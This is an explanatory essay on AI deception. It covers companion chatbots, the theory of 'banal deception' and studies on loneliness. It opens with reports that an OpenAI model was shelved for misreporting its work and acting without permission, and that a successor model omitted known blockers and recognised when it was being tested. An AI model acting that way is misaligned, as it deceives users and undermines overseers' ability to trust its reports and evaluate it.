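*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside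 tools when this might be unsafe. It is unclear from the public reports whether the dishonesty alone would have been enough for OpenAI to cancel the release.

The word "deception" in the coverage comes from the newspaper account. In LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more mildly that the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". Both descriptions could be accurate, but only "deception" suggests that the model knew its reports were false. Summerfield and colleagues warn about this gap in wording, and outsiders cannot tell which description fits without the test results. The decision shows that a developer considered false reports to users serious enough to count against a release. Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", and that developers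 have to balance keeping a model within its limits against having it give up too easily.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI published its next system card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has a section called "Blocker Deception", a blocker being an obstacle that stops the model from finishing a task. In a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released them anyway. The summary doesn't compare them with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it doesn't show whether they are more honest than that model.

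MASK would not detect these omissions, because Ren and colleagues deliberately restricted it to explicit falsehoods. Whether an omission deceives depends on what the user goes on to believe. Someone who asked for a repaired program and receives a report with no mention of a problem will naturally assume that the program works. That user holds a false belief, rather than merely lacking information as in the hidden newspaper example. A user who knows that these reports are often incomplete may not assume this.

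OpenAI's summary also mentions that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model reports its work more honestly in tests than in ordinary use, its scores will be too favourable. thezvi therefore reads similar scores on successive models as a sign of decline. But the bias can also run the other way. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language report on a post that OpenAI published in December, mentions OpenAI research in which models that reasoned more about the tests obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. OpenAI responds by combining fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with other AI systems that search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real use matters most to users because it can show how often models mislead people who have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

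## Deception that users go along with

Someone who asks a coding model for a report on its work wants a true one, but users sometimes go along with a pretence, as when they wish Alexa goodnight knowing that Amazon's voice assistant will not sleep. In *Deceitful Media*, the media historian Simone Natale (2021) calls this "banal deception". He considers it a basic part of any program that converses with people, whether or not anyone is using the program to cheat them.

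Natale's argument begins with the history of AI. Turing proposed judging a machine by its effect on an interrogator. Researchers have since studied how people react to machines and designed programs around those reactions. Many of them hoped to build real intelligence and saw programs that merely seemed intelligent as a step towards it. Natale concludes that the field has so far produced machines that people perceive as intelligent. In *Inteligência Artificial, comunicação e enganação*, a Portuguese version of the book's introduction, he says the key question is how intelligent people perceive machines to be, rather than how intelligent the machines are.

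Natale compares chatbots with cinema. A projector shows still pictures in quick succession, and the audience sees movement. Cinema's inventors drew on decades of research into vision to create this illusion, and film would not work without it. Audiences know this and enjoy the film. In Natale's view, chatbots rely on people's readiness to treat things as social partners, much as films rely on the limits of eyesight. He adds that nobody blames a painter for using perspective to make a flat canvas look deep, yet people object when software developers use what they know about illusions.

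This argument is now less convincing about intelligence than about social life. A program that repairs software either works or doesn't, whatever its user thinks of it, whereas a friendly manner depends much more on how people perceive it. Natale exposes the appearance of human intelligence in machines as an illusion, but a reviewer of the book in the journal *spheres* thinks equating intelligence with human thinking is no less an illusion.

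### Five marks of banal deception

Banal deception is part of ordinary life. The communication researcher Andrea Guzman interviewed people who used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and found that they wondered whether it was making them lazy and whether it was rude to talk to a phone in front of others, rather than puzzling over the boundary between humans and machines.

The deception is also useful to the user. People already know how to talk to someone, so a device with a name and a voice fits easily into a household, and it can be fun.

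Users who go along with a machine's deception do not think of it as deception or ask whether anyone is deceiving them. Natale calls this "obliviousness", but he rejects the older explanation that people treat computers socially only when they are not thinking. Users jokingly ask Siri whether it is human, and they deliberately say goodnight to it.

Alexa has a voice and a name but no face, so users imagine a personality, a class and a race for it, and different users imagine different characters. Natale borrows the term "low definition" for technology that leaves this much to the imagination. He thinks low definition explains why voice assistants have become more influential than humanoid robots, which leave less to imagine. The price of a robot must matter too.

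Finally, designers program the deception. Natale calls it deception and not just illusion because "deception" implies that somebody worked towards the effect. To create that effect, designers have to imagine a typical user, and he says that for much of computing's history they imagined an educated white man.

Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, gives the example of ChatGPT, which displays its answers word by word. The computer scientist Toby Walsh regards this as one of the design choices behind its success, and Natale thinks it encourages users to see the program as a person. But a language model produces text piece by piece, so displaying it as it arrives also spares the user a wait. Voice assistants' jokes are a clearer example. According to Natale and Depounti (2024), in *Artificial Sociality*, teams of creative writers script the assistants' answers to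 common questions and add irony to make them sound spontaneous.

### ELIZA's users

Natale traces these techniques to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "you" and "I", and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", it could answer "What makes you think I hate you?" even though it had no information about what hatred is.

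Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats," she assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption herself, so the program doesn't need a reason. In Natale's terms, the script was low definition, since it left users to fill in what was missing.

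People now use "ELIZA effect" to mean the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. Weizenbaum's most famous example was his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months but, after a few exchanges with it, asked him to leave the room. Unlike the vice president who quarrelled with ELIZA over the teletype, she knew she was typing to a program. Her request may not have involved any false belief, since someone writing a diary also prefers not to have her employer reading over her shoulder.

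Narain (2024), in *Book Review*, reads Natale as arguing that such projection is fundamental to how people deal with all conversational programs, not just early ones. Natale's history of later programs supports at least the claim that the techniques persisted. From 1991, the annual Loebner Prize contest rewarded the chatbots that best imitated human conversation. According to the *spheres* review, Natale thinks the contest taught people more about the psychology of judges than about progress in AI, and that some of its tricks reappeared in Alexa and Siri. There they kept up the feeling of a social exchange without making anyone think the assistant was human.

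### Being polite to a computer

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass tested whether people apply social rules to machines that they know are machines. In one experiment behind their 1996 book *The Media Equation*, participants learned some facts from a computer and took a test, after which the computer told them that it had taught them well. Some then rated its teaching on the same computer, others on a different one or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, just as people tend to praise someone's work more warmly to that person than to others. Yet participants denied that they would be polite to a computer.

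The comparison makes it unlikely that participants were sparing the programmers' feelings. The programmers could have read the ratings wherever people entered them, so that motive should have made everyone equally generous.

The effect may not have lasted. In 2023 Evelien Heyselaar published a direct replication in which participants did not treat a desktop computer this way. She suggested that people may do so only while a technology is new. Her result does not show whether people have changed since the 1990s or whether the original finding was partly luck. If the effect does fade with familiarity, that would be a problem for Natale's comparison with cinema, because films still appear to move however many one has seen. The replication is weak evidence about how users treat fluent chatbots, which are much newer than desktop computers and behave far more like people.

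### The call to the hair salon

Natale's *Deceitful Media* opens with Google's demonstration of Duplex in May 2018. The company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording of the program phoning a hair salon and booking an appointment. Its synthetic voice paused and hesitated, and the woman who answered seemed to take it for a person. Some commentators called this deliberate deception. Others suspected Google had faked the recording, because in the calls it released the businesses never identified themselves, there was no background noise and nobody asked for a contact number. Natale thinks this dispute over whether Duplex could pass for human left out the deception that remains even when people can tell they are dealing with a machine.

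The woman at the salon did not go along with an illusion, because she had no idea there was one, and it was of little use to her. In his 2024 article, Natale accepts that voice assistants able to pass as human go beyond banal deception. A customer who asked Duplex to make a booking would have known that a program was calling, so the call could have misled the person who answered it without misleading the customer.

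### What the user gets wrong

On the traditional definition, deception requires a false belief, and it is hard to say what false belief a user holds if she knows that Alexa is a machine. Natale (2024) suggests that belief is not all or nothing. Many people who follow influencers know how much staging goes into the posts, yet they feel close to the influencers and treat the posts as showing who they really are. He notes that scholars of religion have also found the boundary between belief and disbelief to be porous.

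This is true of some people, but people can also have feelings that don't match their beliefs without half-believing anything. A visitor to a tower may feel afraid on a glass floor while being quite sure that it will hold. Similarly, Natale cites research on the companion chatbot Replika in which users became strongly attached to it although they knew it was software. An attachment is not a mistake in itself. Someone can say goodnight to Alexa without acting on a false belief, though she would be acting on one if she lowered her voice so as not to wake it.

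The Mars rover *Perseverance* is a simpler case. NASA's press office writes the rover's posts in the first person, and Natale mentions critics who asked whether this was a form of deception. The first-person voice is a convention, as it is in a letter to a child from the family dog, and a follower who understands it isn't deceived in any ordinary sense.

Natale could give a better answer, that users may be wrong about something other than whether the machine is human. The friendly voice hides how the device works, what data it collects and whose interests it serves. The *spheres* review quotes his description of what lies behind Alexa: infrastructure, hardware and software, together with labour that Amazon's customers never see. A user who thinks that Alexa simply answers her, and has no idea what Amazon records, is mistaken in the ordinary sense. If Amazon intended that mistake, it deceived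 her on the traditional definition too.

However, she is not going along with that mistake, because she doesn't know about it. She says goodnight knowingly, perhaps without any false belief, but she never agreed to be mistaken or uninformed about the data. Natale's theory connects the two by supposing that the pleasant illusion makes people less likely to think about the company. This claim about users' psychology may well be right, but it needs evidence from users. Narain finds the book short of such evidence, particularly on how voice assistants affect different groups of people, and also thinks its history of AI is too centred on the West.

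Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, put more weight on the user's share. They argue that chatbot deception is "co-produced" by a model's training and the user's projections, which makes responsibility difficult to assign. They hope that users who recognise their part in the deception can withdraw from it. This seems reasonable practical advice, although they accept that children are less able to follow it. Co-production is less convincing as an account of responsibility, because the victim of a confidence trick also contributes his trust, and this doesn't normally make it harder to say who cheated him.

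### Whether everything becomes deception

Natale anticipates the objection that he has made the concept of deception meaningless by equating it with normal perception. He invites this objection by using an example from the philosopher Mark Wrathall, in which a walker in the woods mistakes a bush for a deer. The same ability to pick out patterns might reveal a real danger on another day, so being open to deception is part of being able to see. But when there really is a deer, the walker makes no mistake, so perception does not always involve deception just because it can fail.

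Some of Natale's examples of media are as hard to accept. MP3 files save space by leaving out sound that people would not hear. Natale includes them among the media that engineers fitted to the limits of human senses, and he says that all such media incorporate banal deception to some extent. But a listener who enjoys the song and has no opinion about its frequencies is not wrong about anything. The same goes for people who feel close to one another on a video call. They may briefly forget the distance between them, but few would give the wrong answer if someone asked where the other person was.

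Natale replies that deception ranges from fraud and lies to less clear-cut forms that people often don't recognise as deception. He thinks that one can fully understand fraud only by studying these less obvious forms as well. The same friendly voice that helps people use a device might later help its maker sell them things or influence their politics. If a company can move so easily from one use to the other, it makes sense to study them together.

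The reply does not fully meet the objection. If deception comes in degrees, that would explain the borderline cases, but some cases could still involve no deception, just as some people are not bald at all. A spectrum also needs something that varies along it, and the obvious candidates, such as the designers' effort to make the machine seem human, the user's ignorance and the potential harm, do not vary together. Duplex's designers worked to make it sound human, and the woman at the salon did not know she was talking to a machine, but a correct booking did her little harm. Replika's users know they are talking to a machine, yet may have much more at stake. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) also look for gradations in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, and anyone who proposes such a scale has to specify what it measures.

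The concept has also become looser. In 2021 Natale wrote that banal deception always has some potential value for the user. By 2024 Natale wrote only that it can have such value, and included the false information that ChatGPT produces in its normal operation, which Hicks and colleagues call bullshit. A wrong answer about a medicine is ordinary, but it is not useful to the patient, who has not agreed to any illusion. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan et al., 2025) also uses the term for ChatGPT's misleading answers. According to Narwane and colleagues, the most common kind in that study was the over-simplified response. If the term covers those, it no longer requires that people go along with an illusion, as a cinema audience does.

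Natale has also changed how he treats intention. In the book, he prefers the word "deception" because it implies agency by designers. In the later article, he warns against requiring a clearly identified deceiver, since outsiders can rarely trace a feature to anyone's decision. One could reconcile these positions by saying that designers intend an effect, such as a friendly impression, but not a false belief. However, that would make banal deception more like stagecraft than lying.

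### Designing with illusions or without them

Narain would have liked the book to include guidelines for ethical design. Umbrello and Natale (2024) offer something similar in *Reframing Deception for Human-Centered AI*. They distinguish banal deception from "strong" deception, which is deliberate, and propose that designers develop banal deception for social good while avoiding its risks. A warm voice that gets a forgetful man to take his tablets might be an example. *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics* (2023) similarly argues that people become attached to objects so readily that trying to eliminate deception altogether could be pointless.

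In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, Michal Luria argues that designers should leave out illusions such as a well-timed "hmm" or a chatbot telling users how much it enjoys talking to them. It is a weak objection that people will grow attached to objects anyway, as drivers do when they name their cars, because designers can still choose not to add features that encourage attachment.

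Her proposal would have a drawback if humanlike cues make programs easier to use, as Natale believes. Narwane and colleagues think assistance is so hard to separate from deception because the same cues serve both. One way to separate them is to ask whether a cue would still help someone who knew exactly why it was there. A sound indicating that a device is listening would pass this test, but a chatbot's remark that it has been lonely would probably fail, unless the user was enjoying it as fiction.

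### Artificial sociality

In their 2024 article, Natale and Depounti apply the theory to simulated sociality, which they call "artificial sociality". Developers gather data on how people behave towards one another, then use it to build programs that behave similarly. With language models, training does much of this work automatically, so it is hard even for computer scientists to say what a model has learned about social life. The data contain only observable behaviour. Human sociality also involves empathy, which Natale and Depounti think these programs lack, so the machine is social only in the perception of the person observing it. They infer that deception is the default in such programs.

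That inference needs a further step, because an appearance deceives only those who take it for the real thing. Two of their own examples differ in this respect. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said he believed that LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, was sentient. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and he began to worry that such programs might make people think the software had feelings. If neither program felt anything, Lemoine had a false belief, whereas Roose worried that other people might form one.

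Natale and Depounti are more persuasive on control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that a machine can be highly automated and still leave its user in charge, as lifts and cameras do. Replika fits this ideal badly. It sends encouraging messages unprompted and brings up unexpected topics, which makes it seem spontaneous. Its users want that spontaneity, but they also want to customise the character. A voice assistant that responds only to its name leaves the user more control, though the irony its writers script also helps it seem spontaneous.

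Depounti and Natale (2025), in *Decoding Artificial Sociality*, describe how such programs are becoming a normal part of digital platforms. According to Loughborough University's summary, *The 'illusion' of social AI*, the article claims that companies deliberately cultivate an illusion of friendship or understanding to increase engagement. One example is Spotify's "AI DJ", which has a friendly human voice. Evidence of such a policy would help to show the intention to deceive that is hard to find in banal deception. Still, a company can want its DJ to sound friendly without wanting listeners to think that the DJ likes them.

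### What a label should change

If Natale is right, telling people that they are dealing with a machine should correct mistakes about who is speaking and change little else. The woman at the salon would have learned from a notice at the start of the call that she was speaking to a machine. But Alexa's owners already know that it is a machine, and they still wish it goodnight. Natale and Depounti add that programs often advertise their mechanical nature, and that some people may enjoy talking to ChatGPT because it isn't human. A label could make it more appealing to those users.

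The theory is less clear about whether fuller explanations would help. Natale hopes to make users less oblivious by exposing the mechanisms of banal deception, but people who know how a projector works still see the picture move. An explanation might leave the illusion intact but correct the beliefs around it. A user who learned that her companion app sends unrequested messages to keep her subscribed might find it just as charming but tell it less. Narwane and colleagues favour friction, meaning features that interrupt the flow of a conversation, and audits that follow users' conversations over time instead of examining single screenshots.

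Experiments on disclosure can test part of Natale's theory. If people who already knew a chatbot was a machine lost most of their attachment to it when reminded, that would count strongly against the theory. The theory would gain support if the reminder didn't change their attachment but learning about the company's motives changed what they were willing to confide.

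## Whether a machine that feigns feeling deceives, and who answers for it

Suppose a man opens a companion app after three days away, and the first thing on the screen is "I missed you". He has read the label under the character's name that identifies it as an AI. He therefore knows the message comes from an AI, so if the greeting deceives him, it must be about something else.

### What a machine can misrepresent

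In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher holds that a robot deceives when it gives a signal that violates people's usual expectations of such signals, typically because it is false or misleading, and when this serves some further purpose of the robot or of somebody else. He has robots with bodies in mind, but the definition works equally well for chatbots. He sorts deceptive signals by what they are about:

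- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the machine. A medical robot might mislead a patient about his health to tempt him into unnecessary treatment.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the machine has an ability or inner state that it lacks.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability or inner state that the machine has. A robot does this if it turns its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on filming.

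"I missed you" is superficial state deception if the program missed nobody. It could also hide a scheme for keeping subscribers. Suppose the company has found that users who get this greeting cancel less often, so the app sends it to anyone who stays away for two days. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a machine's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him.

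### Whether behaviour is enough

Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. His partner, for example, cannot observe his feelings for her and has to go by what he says and does. If he is consistently loving, she has good reason to believe that he loves her. Danaher applies the same standard to machines and calls this view "ethical behaviourism". He claims only that behaviour is the best evidence of love that anyone has, not that love consists of loving behaviour.

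One might object that his partner knows he has a brain. Danaher replies that some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave more or less like anyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings after seeing a scan. He thinks it would be hard to dismiss a person's feelings even if a scan showed no brain tissue at all. But this example is persuasive partly because the imagined person is otherwise human, with parents and a childhood, and a chatbot has neither.

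Danaher takes a robot's signals at face value only if its behaviour is consistent and reasonably complete. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, but if it follows people around the room with its gaze and describes their clothes, it probably can. A robot that professes affection and then acts against its owner's interests may be a false friend. If it professes affection but does little else that friends do, Danaher considers the affection unsophisticated, though not false.

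By these tests, "I missed you" is hard to defend. Someone who misses a friend thinks about him while he is away. An ordinary chatbot runs only when it has text to process, so for those three days it probably did nothing that concerned the man. It can hardly have felt his absence, whatever it may feel while it produces the greeting, so "I'm glad you're back" would be harder to fault.

More generally, it is hard to treat a language model's words as evidence of feeling, because behaviour is evidence of a feeling only if it is more likely when the feeling is present than when it is absent. A model trained on many descriptions of reunions would probably produce "I missed you" either way, whereas a dog that whines at the door did not learn to whine from descriptions. Danaher could point out that people also learn the language of feeling from others, but people express feeling by crying long before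 they can talk.

It is also unclear whether the model or the character it plays has to behave consistently. With a different prompt, the same model may write that it has no feelings and misses nobody, so the model fails the test. The companion may still pass if the test applies only to the character, because the man only ever meets that character. Danaher did not have to choose between the two, because his robots each have one body.

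### What the owner of a robot dog believes

*The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) criticises giving robot pets to lonely old people. Its main example is AIBO, Sony's plastic robot dog, which expressed six programmed "emotions" by wagging its tail or changing the colour of its eyes. Few people could have mistaken it for a living dog, yet promotional material called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts".

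Sparrow argues that a companion must be able to share experiences, and that a robot has none. He thinks affection adds something to a life only as part of a worthwhile relationship, which is impossible with something that feels nothing. In his view, owners could love a robot as they might love a real pet only if they believed that it loved them back. If they sincerely report such love while admitting that it is a robot, he infers that they subconsciously hold this mistaken belief.

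He thinks people owe it to themselves to see the world accurately. He considers this duty weak, since self-deception sometimes does good, but thinks it forbids devoting time and energy to a worthless relationship. He regards the owner as foolish rather than unethical. Makers act unethically if they intend the delusion, and perhaps also if they can foresee it.

Sparrow illustrates what is wrong with such comforts by imagining grandparents in a drab nursing home connected to a machine that convinces them they are dancing at balls and skiing downhill. He says few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents learned the truth and chose to stay connected. The example is most troubling when the grandparents are completely deceived, unlike the man with the app.

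The inference to a subconscious belief is the weakest part of the argument. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on work about why fiction moves people to deny that affection for robot pets is sentimental. Readers can grieve for Anna Karenina without believing at any level that she lived, and an owner's affection might work the same way. Sparrow could answer that readers do not expect Anna to comfort them in return.

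Some people want a robot dog because it is not a real dog. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes someone who had lost a dog, could not face losing another and thought a robot would be "perfect". Another person liked the idea of a pet that needs no food or exercise and does not die in a dozen years. These comments show that people can want such a product while knowing what it is, but they do not show what those people would believe after living with one. Sparrow thinks people become attached to a real pet largely because of the demands it makes, so he would expect them to be disappointed with a robot.

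Sparrow is less sceptical about animals. When critics deny that dogs have emotions, he replies that the burden of proof is on them, and that the same doubts would leave us unsure about other people. Danaher makes much the same argument about robots, so Sparrow needs a reason to accept it for animals and reject it for machines. He suggests that flesh has peculiar expressive capacities, but does not develop the point.

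### Relationships without reciprocity

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, describes a graduate student who said she would exchange her boyfriend for a "sophisticated Japanese robot" if it behaved caringly. The student would happily supply the illusion that somebody was there, so she does not seem to hold a false belief. Turkle (2007) objects in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* that a relationship also depends on what the other party feels. People may refuse us affection, but they are capable of feeling it. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) quotes her as saying that people are drawn to screens by "companionship without the demands of friendship".

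Turkle and her colleagues tested how far knowledge changes such responses. They introduced thirty children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. The children treated it as a creature, and when one of its arms broke, they tried to comfort it. Cog's main developer then spent about half an hour with each child, showing how it tracked eyes and imitated movements and explaining that it ran on a long list of instructions. Within minutes the children were again competing for its attention. Turkle thinks eye contact and similar behaviour push "Darwinian buttons", meaning that they trigger responses that evolved for dealing with living things. But the children may not have been ignoring what they had learned, since, as Turkle notes, seeing a scan of someone's brain does not stop us relating to that person.

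According to The Society Pages, Turkle relies heavily on authenticity but never systematically defines it. Slee (2012), in *Alone Together II*, adds that plenty of human conversation is inauthentic too, such as a cashier's "Have a nice day". That is true, but customers recognise the cashier's phrase as a convention. An app's "I missed you" might also become a convention, like "Dear" at the start of a letter, though someone who opens the app because they are lonely is less likely to hear it that way.

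### Mistakes nobody intended, and shared performances

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, think that anyone who believes a robot cares about them is being deceived, even if nobody intended them to believe it. They focus on the person deceived rather than the deceiver. One of their examples is baby dolls in dementia care. Manufacturers designed the dolls as toys, but many patients believe theirs is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed for it.

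Sharkey and Sharkey also cite mimicry in animals, but mimicry persists because it misleads, whereas the doll misleads patients by accident, so it would be more natural to say that the patients are mistaken about it. The broad use of "deceive" causes fewer problems here than it might elsewhere, because Sharkey and Sharkey do not regard all deception as wrong. They judge it by its likely effects on individuals and society, and accept that Paro, a robot seal, can help vulnerable people.

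Coeckelbergh (2018), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, prefers to avoid the word "deception". He starts from an essay by the software designer Bruce Tognazzini, who compared interfaces to stage magic. Tognazzini wanted designers to be honest outside the show, so that people know the computer has no warmth even if the character does. The label in the companion app follows this advice.

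Coeckelbergh objects that users do not experience reality and illusion separately. A Pokémon Go player who crosses a street to find a creature has a single experience that includes both. He therefore describes these cases as performances that designers, users and machines create together. The question is then whether a performance is good for the people in it, not whether the machine's emotions are real. On this view, the man with the app helps perform the reunion when he answers "I missed you too".

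This describes a willing user well, but Coeckelbergh assumes that people generally know they are seeing a performance. Thongbue Wongbandue packed a suitcase to meet Big sis Billie, and it is hard to explain what went wrong without saying that no woman was waiting in the apartment. Coeckelbergh wants to avoid that sort of claim about reality, though he concedes that a performance becomes a problem if someone claims the machine really has emotions.

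### If nobody knows whether the machine feels

Sparrow assumes that robots feel nothing, and says that his arguments would no longer apply if one ever acquired a real personality. Sharkey and Sharkey say that robots cannot feel now or in the foreseeable future. If it is unknown whether a chatbot feels anything, they can say only that the man who believes it missed him may be deceived. Their concern about harm still applies, because a company that uses his attachment to sell him things he does not need harms him whether or not the program is fond of him.

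In this situation, Sparrow's duty to see the world accurately would count against certainty either way. A maker who advertised "real emotions" would be much like Michael, who assured Gertrude that a bridge was safe when he had no idea whether it was. If the bridge had been safe, he would not have deceived her about that, but he still shouldn't have given the assurance.

Turkle could no longer say that the companion gives nothing back. But she also thinks these machines raise questions more about human vulnerability than about what machines can do, and her worry that people will come to prefer undemanding company does not depend on what the companion feels. Coeckelbergh's account is unaffected, since he deliberately leaves aside what the machine is.

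Danaher intends his account for this kind of uncertainty. He adds that when we do not know to whom we owe duties, it is better to include too many beings than too few. That may be a good rule for deciding how to treat a chatbot, but it is not a reason to believe its greetings are sincere. The man could follow the rule by not tormenting the companion, without paying a subscription to keep it company.

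### Who answers for the sentence

Sharkey and Sharkey deny that a robot can be responsible for deception, because it can do only what people have programmed or trained it to do. Even when robots in one experiment evolved misleading signals, people had designed the conditions and set the goal. Their role shows that people share the responsibility, but it is not enough to show that the robot has none, since upbringing shapes people too and we still hold them responsible.

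Coeckelbergh argued in 2018 that machines fail when they try to take responsibility, because they react instead of responding. That is harder to defend now that a chatbot can write a long and convincing apology. If the user accepts it, the performance has succeeded by Coeckelbergh's own standard. But there are more practical reasons not to hold the model responsible. Sparrow asks in a footnote how anyone would punish a machine. A model also cannot pay compensation or decide how its next version will behave.

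Sharkey and Sharkey say that developers and sellers bear some responsibility for a harmful deception they should have foreseen. The makers of a robot pet may want only to amuse a child, but they can foresee that the child may take it for a living animal. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains a model's general manner is partly responsible if the model readily professes love to lonely people, even though the developer usually does not know who will talk to it.

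An operator who writes a persona prompt makes a more specific choice. If the prompt tells a companion to say that it missed the user, the operator has chosen that claim and probably knows what sort of people will read it. Someone who uses the chatbot against another person, as a romance fraudster does, also chooses the victim and wants them to believe something false. The same is true of a man who has a chatbot write his messages to a woman he is courting. "I missed you" might be true of him, but she would be wrong, as Roxane was, about who came up with the words.

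Coeckelbergh holds users partly responsible because they help create the performance. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that people have much choice about responding to a machine that seems to need them. Both can be right about different users. Someone who sets an app to greet him affectionately has little reason to complain when it does, but he has not agreed to let the company exploit the affection.

Danaher argues for holding companies to a higher standard when they sell a machine as a friend. The philosopher Avishai Margalit distinguishes "thin" relations, such as a market exchange, from "thick" ones, such as friendship, which involve duties of loyalty. Danaher thinks such a machine can have a thick relation with its user, so a company that secretly uses it against the user betrays them.

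This argument works only if the friendship is real, so a critic who thinks it is fake cannot use it. Danaher also mentions fiduciary duties, such as a lawyer's legal duty to be loyal to clients. Such a duty would not depend on whether anyone can be friends with a chatbot, but lawmakers would have to extend it well beyond the few professional relationships it now covers.

### A persona in a Turing test

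In Jones and Bergen's experiments, giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate. The researchers wrote that persona, so they should be held responsible for its effect. OpenAI supplied a model capable of adopting it.

This may not be deception under Danaher's definition. The interrogators knew that one witness was a machine trying to fool them, so a false answer from it didn't violate their expectations of the game. If someone used the same prompt for a dating profile, the people who replied would expect sincere answers, and the person who set it up would be mainly responsible.

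### A companion that claims to be human

When a companion chatbot tells a sincere questioner that it is a human woman in New York, the claim is false whether or not the chatbot has feelings. Danaher's behaviourism does not excuse the claim either, since anyone who went to the address it gave could have found that nothing besides the chatbot's own words supported the claim.

Meta created Big sis Billie and ran the service, so it could not pass responsibility for her to a separate operator. Its standards allowed the chatbot to say that she was real, and a company that allows this can foresee that some users will believe it, even with an "AI" label on the screen. Wongbandue's own share of the responsibility seems very small, given how confused he was.

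When the developer and operator are separate companies, blame depends more on the instructions. If the operator's prompt told the chatbot to claim to be human, the operator is the most to blame. If the prompt only described a flirtatious character, the developer bears more of the blame, because it could have trained the model to drop the character when a user sincerely asks whether it is human. The case is different for a user who has asked for a love story and wants the character to stay in it, though a model may not reliably distinguish the two.

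### Feelings that nobody asked for

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose that it loved him, though presumably nobody had instructed it to. Such declarations can come from the training text or from raters who prefer warm replies, so the developer is best placed to address them. Before 2023 the developer might have claimed to be surprised, but that excuse is much weaker now that the behaviour is well known.

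What the developer should do is less obvious. Training the model to deny all feeling would prevent some false beliefs if it feels nothing. But if it does feel something, the denial would conceal that, and Danaher would count this as hidden state deception if it served some further purpose, such as avoiding awkward publicity. A safer course is to train the model to say that it is an AI and that whether it feels anything is an open question. It could still truthfully tell a user who has been away for three days that it was not waiting for him.

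## Effects on people who confide in chatbots

Most people who confide in chatbots probably know that an AI writes the messages, even when a companion app greets them with "I missed you." The conversations could still do them good or harm. A woman might feel comforted because she wrongly thinks the program cares about her. She might grow attached to it without believing anything false, and then see less of her friends. Or the app might keep her talking when she had meant to go to bed. Deception, on the traditional definition, requires a false belief, but people can neglect their friends or lose sleep without one.

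### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an April 2023 experiment that tested whether talking to a chatbot makes people feel less lonely. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of several 15-minute activities and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. They told some participants that the chatbot they would talk to was a person, and analysed only those in this group who believed it.

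| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot introduced as AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell about as much after people talked with a chatbot they knew was a chatbot as after they talked with a person, so the benefit did not depend on mistaking the machine for a human. Loneliness fell most among people who made that mistake, but this is weak evidence that the mistake helped. Only 37 per cent of those told the chatbot was a person believed it, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. They also started out lonelier, so their loneliness had more room to fall.

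A year later, the same researchers had people talk to a chatbot based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. Among the 314 people who completed all seven days, loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. Another 362 people only reported their loneliness each day, and their scores were about 5.5 points higher than the chatbot users' scores after sessions. That gap did not grow during the week, and loneliness gradually declined in both groups. The chatbot therefore seems to have given repeated short-term relief, but the experiment does not show that this led to a lasting improvement.

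In a further experiment, 1,381 people talked to one of three versions of the program. A warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal, unemotional assistant reduced it by 2.1. A version that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no significant difference. In a statistical analysis, the degree to which people felt heard explained most of the companion's advantage.

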